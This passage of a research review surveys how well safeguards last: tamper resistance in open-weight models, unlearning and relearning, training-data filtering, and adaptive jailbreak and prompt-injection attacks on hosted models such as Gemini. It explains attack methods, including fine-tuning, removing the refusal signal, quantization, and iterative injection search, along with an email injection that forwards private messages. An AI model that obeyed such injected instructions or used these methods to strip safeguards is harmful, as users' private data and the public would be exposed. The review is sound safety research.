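The table shows each method's average ratio on Stable Diffusion 1.4, taken over five artists for IMMA and CLAMP and four groups of artists for MIMA. The data column combines several changes for IMMA and CLAMP but covers only reworded captions for MIMA.

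| Method | Assumed attacker | Different data | Larger training steps | Rewritten starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | – |

With larger steps, MIMA's immunized models learned every artist's style better than the originals did. The larger steps lowered the ratios mainly by improving the immunized models' results rather than by worsening the originals'. For IMMA, average similarity rose by 0.100 on the immunized models and fell by only 0.009 on the originals.

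Some protection survived. For the illustrator Kelly McKernan, CLAMP's ratio fell only from 37.2 to 31.9 when the attacker combined the data changes, while IMMA's fell from 23.6 to −1.5. But CLAMP protected her work less well against the other two departures, with a ratio of 23.8 for larger steps and 16.9 for rewritten weights, and an attacker would choose whichever departure works best.

IMMA is weak partly because its protection is tied much more to the artist's name than to the artist's style. Li and colleagues measured how strongly IMMA's changes to the weights amplified different words. The changes amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times.

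Anticipating the change didn't restore the protection in two tests by Li and colleagues. In one, they immunized IMMA with five differently worded captions instead of one, but captions without the artist's name still lowered the ratio for all five artists, to between 4.4 and 12.8. In the other, they gave both IMMA and CLAMP the attacker's exact step size. The average ratio was about 6 for IMMA and 15 for CLAMP, slightly lower than when the developer had guessed the step size wrong.

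Li and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, meaning that the methods learn to stop one particular attacker. Overfitting explains the captions well but can't fully explain the result for larger steps. If the protection had failed only because the developer assumed the wrong step size, it should have worked once the developer assumed the right one. These methods may be unable to stop an attacker who takes larger steps.

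Developers also rarely have the attacker's data. When Li and colleagues gave CondNum synthetic images instead of real ones, its ratio dropped from 35.6 to 6.5 on a car-recognition task and from 5.6 to −5.0 on flowers.

The language-model results show the largest change. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, three small models immunized with CLAMP gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of test requests. When the attacker tailored the training requests to the immunized model, the rate rose to between 60 and 82 percent. The tailored requests also made fine-tuning more effective on the original models, so part of the rise comes from a generally stronger attack, but the immunized models kept little of their advantage over the originals.

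The study shows that these methods depend on their assumptions. It used old image models and language models of about two billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *TamperBench*, on 21 open language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses. The researchers used nine kinds of tampering, tried 40 variations of each on every model, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

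They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. Careless tampering can ruin a model. Without this limit, the most harmful version of the model Qwen3-8B had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18 percent, down from 59 percent, and its answers would probably have been of little use to anyone planning harm.

Even with the rule, the worst attack on each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, the clearest gain among the defenses. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

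Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defenses themselves on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tuned two of the defenses against a deliberately weakened attack that was short and used little harmful data. Tuning one of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster would have looked successful if tested only against the weakened attack, but every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength one.

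There is little sign that larger models resist better. In preliminary tests of one attack, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The tests covered only safeguards that make a model refuse requests, so they provide no evidence about models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues point out that a language model has usually learned the harmful material long before its developer trains it to refuse. The attacker may therefore only need to get past the refusal.

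Two well-known attacks involve no training. One removes an internal signal the model relies on to refuse, and the other writes the start of the model's answer. In tests, the first was much more effective on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent for TAR.

In these figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rates were 58 percent for SEAM and 6 percent for TAR. TAR resisted this attack fairly well, but it again made the model much less capable, lowering its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 68 to 47 percent. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being worse at answering any request.

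*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection to the field as a whole. Resistance to fine-tuning covers only part of the problem, because people who run a model themselves can easily manipulate its prompts or internal activity.

Kuo and colleagues responded with their own defense, abliteration-resistant training (ART), which simulates the removal of the refusal signal during training. They also combined it with TAR. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded on the 8-billion-parameter model.

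| Defense | Success of fine-tuning | Success of removing the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, but the combination did better than TAR against both attacks, so layering is an improvement. But layering amounts to adding one more attack to the set A, and the test used the same kind of attack that ART had trained against. Even then, the attacker succeeded on 43 percent of requests in the better case and 67 percent in the worse one.

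### What the attacks cost and what developers report

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistance methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have found that the best methods hold for only several hundred training steps.

The number of steps can also make fine-tuning seem harder than it is. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable data could be harder than the training, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

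Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. None of the developers reported training for tamper resistance, and only the developer of gpt-oss reported testing its model before release by trying to tamper with it. Six reported choosing training data with safety in mind. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't evaluate undisclosed safeguards.

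Most of the attacks in these studies used techniques that were already standard when the defenses came out. As with Glaze and Mist, attackers didn't have to wait for better models.

### Weak methods or an impossible goal?

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from their work on TAR that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. The methods could plausibly improve, because they are only a few years old and most train against a narrow range of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest using a wider range, training for longer, or starting during pretraining. TAR also kept some effect in two independent sets of tests, and adding ART improved it.

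The same survey acknowledges that there may be "fundamental limitations" on how deeply any later training can remove what a model has learned. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for a broad class of methods. Domenic Rosati previously led the development of RepNoise.

They start from the number of steps that fine-tuning needs. For the best possible method that uses only gradients, on a smooth bowl-shaped error, this number is about

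√( 2 L d² / ε ),

where L is the maximum curvature of the error, d is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A developer can hardly increase d, because a large pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves L. Making L a hundred times larger multiplies the number of steps by ten, and a large enough L makes training break down altogether.

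The paper's own defense, SpecDef, raises L by greatly enlarging certain factors in the weights and canceling the effect elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay the same. In the paper's tests, once the factors were large enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the protected model at every step size tried. Varying the step size defeated all the earlier defenses. At one setting, TAR failed after an average of 66 steps.

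But an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the largest factor in the weights is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger. If M is 10,000, the attacker can reduce it to 10 with a model about four times larger. If the developer raises M to 100 million, the attacker needs a model about eight times the original size to reach 10. Each time the developer squares M, the model size the attacker needs only doubles.

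SpecDef may therefore stop an attacker who knows nothing about the defense but not one who adapts to it. Even that protection could disappear quickly, because one expert can publish a tool that lets others undo the defense.

The proof covers methods that work by slowing down training, under some standard assumptions about the network. Rosati and colleagues argue that any successful defense will have to work in some other way. The proof doesn't rule out such a defense, and it has little bearing on methods that remove knowledge from a model or keep the model from learning it in the first place.

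Kuo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments, arguing that a defense will stay vulnerable as long as it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. This explains why their attacks worked without teaching the model anything. It applies less well to a model that has to learn a new skill, such as imitating an artist's style it hardly knew.

Open-weight models can't be made to resist all later fine-tuning because, as Casper and colleagues note, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can only hope to make the attack expensive. The most it could cost is what the attacker would pay to get the same ability elsewhere, and nobody has proved how close to that limit a defense could get. Current methods are weak, since small changes to an attack defeat them. Some failures remained even after the developer knew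 the attacker's step size. Those failures and Rosati and colleagues' proof suggest that training against a longer list of attacks won't be enough.

Tamper resistance may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals. A defense called CRL reduced the average harmfulness after this fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. Rosati and colleagues likewise recommend slowing training where nobody is trying to defeat the defense. Even there, SpecDef has a serious drawback because it interferes with all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason for publishing a model's weights.

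## Does removing knowledge from a model last?

If a released model stays vulnerable for as long as dangerous knowledge remains in its weights, as Kuo and colleagues argue, its developer could try to get rid of the knowledge. Researchers use the word "removal" for three quite different measures:

- *Suppressing an answer.* The developer trains the model to refuse certain questions, and the knowledge stays in the weights.
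- *Deleting knowledge from trained weights.* The developer changes a finished model so that it no longer has the knowledge. Researchers call this unlearning.
- *Never training on it.* The developer takes the material out of the training data, so the model doesn't learn it in the first place.

A model that still stores a fact but doesn't output it can look exactly like a model that lacks the fact, since neither gives the right answer. Further training can distinguish them, because a model that lacks the fact has to learn it from new data, while one that still stores it may recover it almost at once, sometimes from data that doesn't contain it. This quick recovery is called relearning.

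### One unlearning method, step by step

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a widely studied unlearning method, and a set of multiple-choice questions for testing such methods. The questions cover biology and cybersecurity facts that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next:

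1. The developer collects a forget set, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and a retain set of ordinary text.
2. The developer chooses a layer and a random vector r.
3. On text from the forget set, training pushes the layer's activations toward r.
4. On text from the retain set, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe the loss as the sum of two squared errors. With h_θ(x) for the layer's activations on text x and h_0(x) for the original model's, it is

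L(θ) = average over forget text of ‖ h_θ(x) − r ‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖ h_θ(x) − h_0(x) ‖².

The number α sets how strongly the developer protects the model's other abilities. When a question involves the forgotten topic, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce the answer. But the loss only controls what one layer passes on, so it doesn't require any change to the weights that store the fact.

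At first, RMU appears to work very well. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

### The facts were still there

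Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If unlearning had really removed the year, the weights would look the same in a world where the right answer was 1949, apart from random variation. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, the condition is

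I( U(θ), Y ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that approximates it. They took facts that a model had learned in its original training and split them into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some groups would not help anyone guess the others. They applied unlearning to all five groups. Then they retrained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups reveal nothing about the fifth, right answers beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge still in the weights. Their measure was:

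recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. Retraining still brought the facts back even when RMU was applied so strongly that it ruined the model's other abilities.

The methods did better on invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model, with recovery rates below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Tests that insert made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

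Łucki and colleagues used much less data. They compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO, and with ordinary refusal training. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. The unprotected model scored 64.4 percent.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
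| Canceling the protection's effect on activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten examples containing none of the forgotten material restored nearly all of the accuracy that RMU had removed. The last attack changed no weights and worked much like the removal of the refusal signal in Kuo and colleagues' tests. On these tests, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on.

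Some of this accuracy may not reflect knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). But the attacks on RMU raised accuracy far above 46 percent. A fairer objection is that RMU's designers assumed an attacker who can only send questions to the model, and had themselves reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set undoes RMU. RMU may still be useful on a company's own servers, where nobody else can change the weights.

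Someone can also bring back the removed knowledge by accident. People often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on a cheaper computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantizing models to 4 bits tended to restore the removed knowledge, while 8-bit models behaved like the full-precision ones.

Rounding can explain this. Suppose weights range from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them by 0.02. Storing each weight in eight bits allows 256 values about 0.008 apart, so the change survives. Four bits allow only 16 values about 0.13 apart, so the old and new weights usually round to the same number and the change disappears.

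Newer tests have found other ways around unlearning. Someone who wants the WHO's founding year can ask who was president of the United States when it was founded. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-hop questions like this one, which require combining several facts. With five unlearning methods, most of the models revealed more knowledge on the multi-hop questions. Reasoning models can also leak information in the intermediate steps they write out before answering. *REDaCT* (2026) counts unlearning in such a model as successful only if nobody can reconstruct the information from those steps either.

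### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

Perhaps these methods fail because they imitate a clean model badly. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained one small network on equal amounts of English and Korean and a clean one on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual network until its outputs in both languages were practically identical to the clean network's.

When the researchers trained both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the clean one. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean one. So the bilingual network's original weights had kept knowledge that no longer showed in its behavior.

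Distillation, which trains a new network to copy another's outputs, may make unlearning last longer. Developers already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The new network copied the useful behavior and resisted relearning much better than the network it was distilled from.

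Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N.

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. This α is unrelated to the α in RMU's loss. With α at 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. Higher values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute.

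At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, while perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

Those figures come from small networks and artificial tasks, such as forgetting multiplication while keeping addition. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning there too, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

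Distillation may carry over some of what a developer wanted to remove. In Draganov and colleagues' poisoning experiments, new models picked up a hidden preference from answers that never seemed to express it. Detailed technical knowledge is probably harder to pass on this way, but a developer would have to check the new model for it.

### Leaving the material out

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, at least for everything the filter catches. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A language model compiled a list of terms from papers on biological threats, and their stronger filter simply dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless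 ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This is good evidence that filtering had not merely suppressed the knowledge, because Łucki and colleagues had recovered suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning on unrelated text.

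The team also trained models on false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions instead.

The attack's ten thousand steps use only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the attack would cost less than $100 in computing time.

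The data may cost an attacker much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on an existing collection of 24,453 documents. The collection's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions, and truly dangerous material could be harder to gather. So the defense depends heavily on whether the attacker can get the missing text in a usable form. That can change after a model's release, and a later model without such a filter might even write the text.

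Filtering also works better against some kinds of harm than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues found similar limits with toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how to filter out offensive hacking without losing the closely related skills that defenders need.

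### Does filtering get stronger as models grow?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a document about farming may contain one sentence on treating an infection. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a placeholder or left them visible but prevented the model from learning to predict them.

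The effect grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much training an attacker would need to teach it medicine. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had undergone RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported a tenfold advantage for document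 filtering over other safeguards. The two studies used different topics, safeguards and measures of success, so neither ratio is likely to hold in general.

Undoing either filtering or RMU also took less fine-tuning, relative to original training, in larger models, though filtering held up better than RMU as models grew.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and, as in the medical experiment, filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. Restoring the ability to predict viral sequences took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) for the 150-million-parameter model, 4.1 to 4.6 for the 650-million one and 14 to 24 for the largest. The researchers report that the share of the original training tokens needed for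 recovery also grew with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's result.

However, the largest model was almost five times larger than the second-largest, and recovering the knowledge cost three to six times as much. Much or all of that increase could be because each training step costs more in a larger model. Even for the largest model, recovery cost only $47 to $79 and used less than half a percent of the original training compute, as estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

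These studies show that filtering leaves a wider gap in larger models, but they compare models of different sizes, each trained from the start on filtered data. A downloaded model doesn't grow, while computing gets cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve. The results therefore don't show that a released model's protection gets stronger, or even stays constant, over time.

It is also uncertain whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy data. Casper and colleagues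 list it as an open question whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became noticeably less effective when the classifier's labeling error rate rose even slightly. A stricter filter can compensate, but it removes more harmless text and lowers the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also labeled their data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to help with labeling.

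Developers may be able to combine filtering with the defenses against fine-tuning described earlier. *DETER* (2026) examines whether using the excluded text in training could make the model harder to fine-tune on the topic.

### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

An attacker doesn't have to put the missing knowledge into the weights. Language models can use information that appears in their context, meaning the text they are given along with a question. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits every kind of removal, including perfect filtering. If M is the original model, M̂ the model without the knowledge and q a question on the removed topic, then a suitable context c can give

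M̂(c + q) ≈ M(q).

Their example starts from simple ideas such as "big", "striped" and "gallops". A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove every mention of tigers, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the simpler ideas as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

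Shumailov and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the same weakness. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put each question after its abstract. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers also fine-tuned the models, every defense failed, even filtering and circuit breaking together.

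The open-book test is easier than using a real search tool, because the model receives exactly the right passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, still treats online retrieval as a limit on any safeguard applied in training. A model may also use only part of what it is told. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an unlearned model regained some, but not all, of its knowledge through a tutoring conversation, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed more.

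O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search directly, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact from a single abstract, but less convincing when the task requires finding and combining hundreds of papers, because a more capable model could save the person months of work. The same filter would protect much less in that case.

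Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter what goes into and comes out of a model. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful about models that run on a company's own servers. A model trained on filtered data has to reason at length about an unfamiliar topic, which gives the company's monitoring software more text to examine. Neither the input and output filters nor the monitoring helps once the weights are public.

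### Stored facts and rediscovered ones

A model could also work out the missing knowledge from what it still has, even if the removal was complete. If an unlearned model recovers a fact much faster than a model that never saw it, the fact was still in the weights. If both need the same effort, the removal was complete, but the defense can still fail because the model can derive the fact.

In the protein experiments, the unfiltered models became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models, which were not trained on any viral proteins, improved about 36 percent as much. They had apparently learned principles from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

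Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested rediscovery more directly. They chose 20 famous algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used unlearning to suppress a model's knowledge of each algorithm, then gave the model programming problems that it could solve within the time limit only by using that algorithm or an equally fast one. The model could run code, received feedback on failed attempts, and had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model recovered at least once.

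| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B (reasoning) | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same nine algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated low in difficulty, but none recovered any of the six rated high.

The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one trained to reason at length recovered more algorithms at every level of help. Weaker unlearning doesn't seem to explain this, since tests of remaining knowledge showed that the reasoning model had forgotten slightly more. With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models recovered every algorithm, which supports Shumailov and colleagues' point about context.

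Zhao and colleagues stress that unlearning may not have removed the algorithms completely, so the models may have recalled some of them instead of reinventing them. They treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on what these models can reinvent. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the limit is a poor guide to what larger models with stronger reasoning could do. Such models may soon recover the nine algorithms that none of these models did.

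Reasoning can't recover some kinds of knowledge. A model may be able to reconstruct Dijkstra's method from the problem the method solves, but it can't deduce that the WHO was founded in 1948 and not 1949. Filtering should therefore last longest for facts that somebody had to look up or measure, such as the results of a particular experiment, although a single retrieved document can supply those facts.

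## Do fixed safeguards on hosted models hold against stronger attackers?

A company that hosts a language model on its own servers can still watch for attacks, add safeguards and close accounts. It can also replace the model, so an attacker who waits for better tools may face a better model too. But a safeguard is usually fixed during an attack, while the attacker can adjust each attempt based on the response to the last one.

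Attackers mainly use jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that a model working for someone else will read and obey them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Google's Gemini to summarize new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker. Closing the account used in an attack is less useful against injections, because that account belongs to the victim.

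### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defenses had almost perfect results in their designers' own tests. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table shows how often the team's automated attacks succeeded.

| Type of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
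|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | above 80% |

The researchers mostly used each defense's original test, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. For Data Sentinel, the percentage is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

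Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and using the score to write a better text. The researchers proposed texts in four ways. They followed the model's gradients, trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, had a language model rewrite the most successful attempts so far, or asked people to write attacks. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

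The original tests missed these weaknesses because they used either a fixed collection of old attacks or a general search method with a small budget. Only about 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed injections got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent. MetaSecAlign's designers trained it on attacks generated in advance, and it learned to resist attacks like those. The methods for protecting open-weight models against fine-tuning had the same problem.

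Keeping the MELON defense secret from attackers didn't help much. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and treats a text as suspicious if the model takes the same action both times. Attackers who knew nothing about this check still succeeded 76 percent of the time, and full knowledge of it raised the rate to 95 percent.

On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

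Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defense can be beaten, not how much effort that takes. The tests therefore leave out much of what a hosting company can do, such as noticing thousands of strange messages from one account. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

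### What Google learned from attacking Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind continuously run automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the tests they describe, an attack succeeded if the model sent private information, such as the user's passport number, to the attacker. A single attack text had to work in many conversations the attacker had never seen. Creating a very successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

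The team used its automated attacks to generate training examples for Gemini 2.5, each paired with a safe response. It then tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. That result alone would have overstated the new model's robustness. The team then reran the attacks from the start, adapting them to Gemini 2.5.

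| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a model rewrites the most promising texts) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (one model writes, another suggests changes) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random strings) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the attacks that use random strings but worked less well against those in ordinary language. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function. The success of TAP, one of the three attack methods, fell by 46 points in the email test but by only about 5 in the calendar test, so much of the protection against TAP may have been specific to the situations in training. The other two methods became much weaker in both tests.

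When the developers added a second safeguard, a warning after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success in the calendar test fell to 6.2 percent. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, so the warning provided most of the protection. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want a model to share their private information with someone they trust. The public version of Gemini has further safeguards that these tests did not include.

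Shi and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better, and they think this partly explains why attacks in ordinary language still worked on Gemini 2.5.

### How attack success depends on the capability gap

The Gemini results mix the effects of better training, a more capable model and adapted attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied capability more directly by having language models try to jailbreak one another. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models so that they would carry out attacks, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers used four known methods of persuading or tricking a model. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attack counted as successful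 if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The typical target followed the curve

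logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

The predicted success rate is 31 percent when attacker and target are equally capable (δ = 0), 72 percent when δ is 1, and 7 percent when δ is −1. The table applies the formula to a model that scores 80 percent and to its replacement.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |

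A model that nobody updates becomes much easier to jailbreak as attackers get better models. Replacing it with a model as capable as the attacker's halves the predicted success rate but doesn't bring it back to 9 percent. That would require the company to stay well ahead of the attackers. A company that keeps its best models to itself might manage this, but someone who had published the weights of the model in the first row couldn't change the result in the second.

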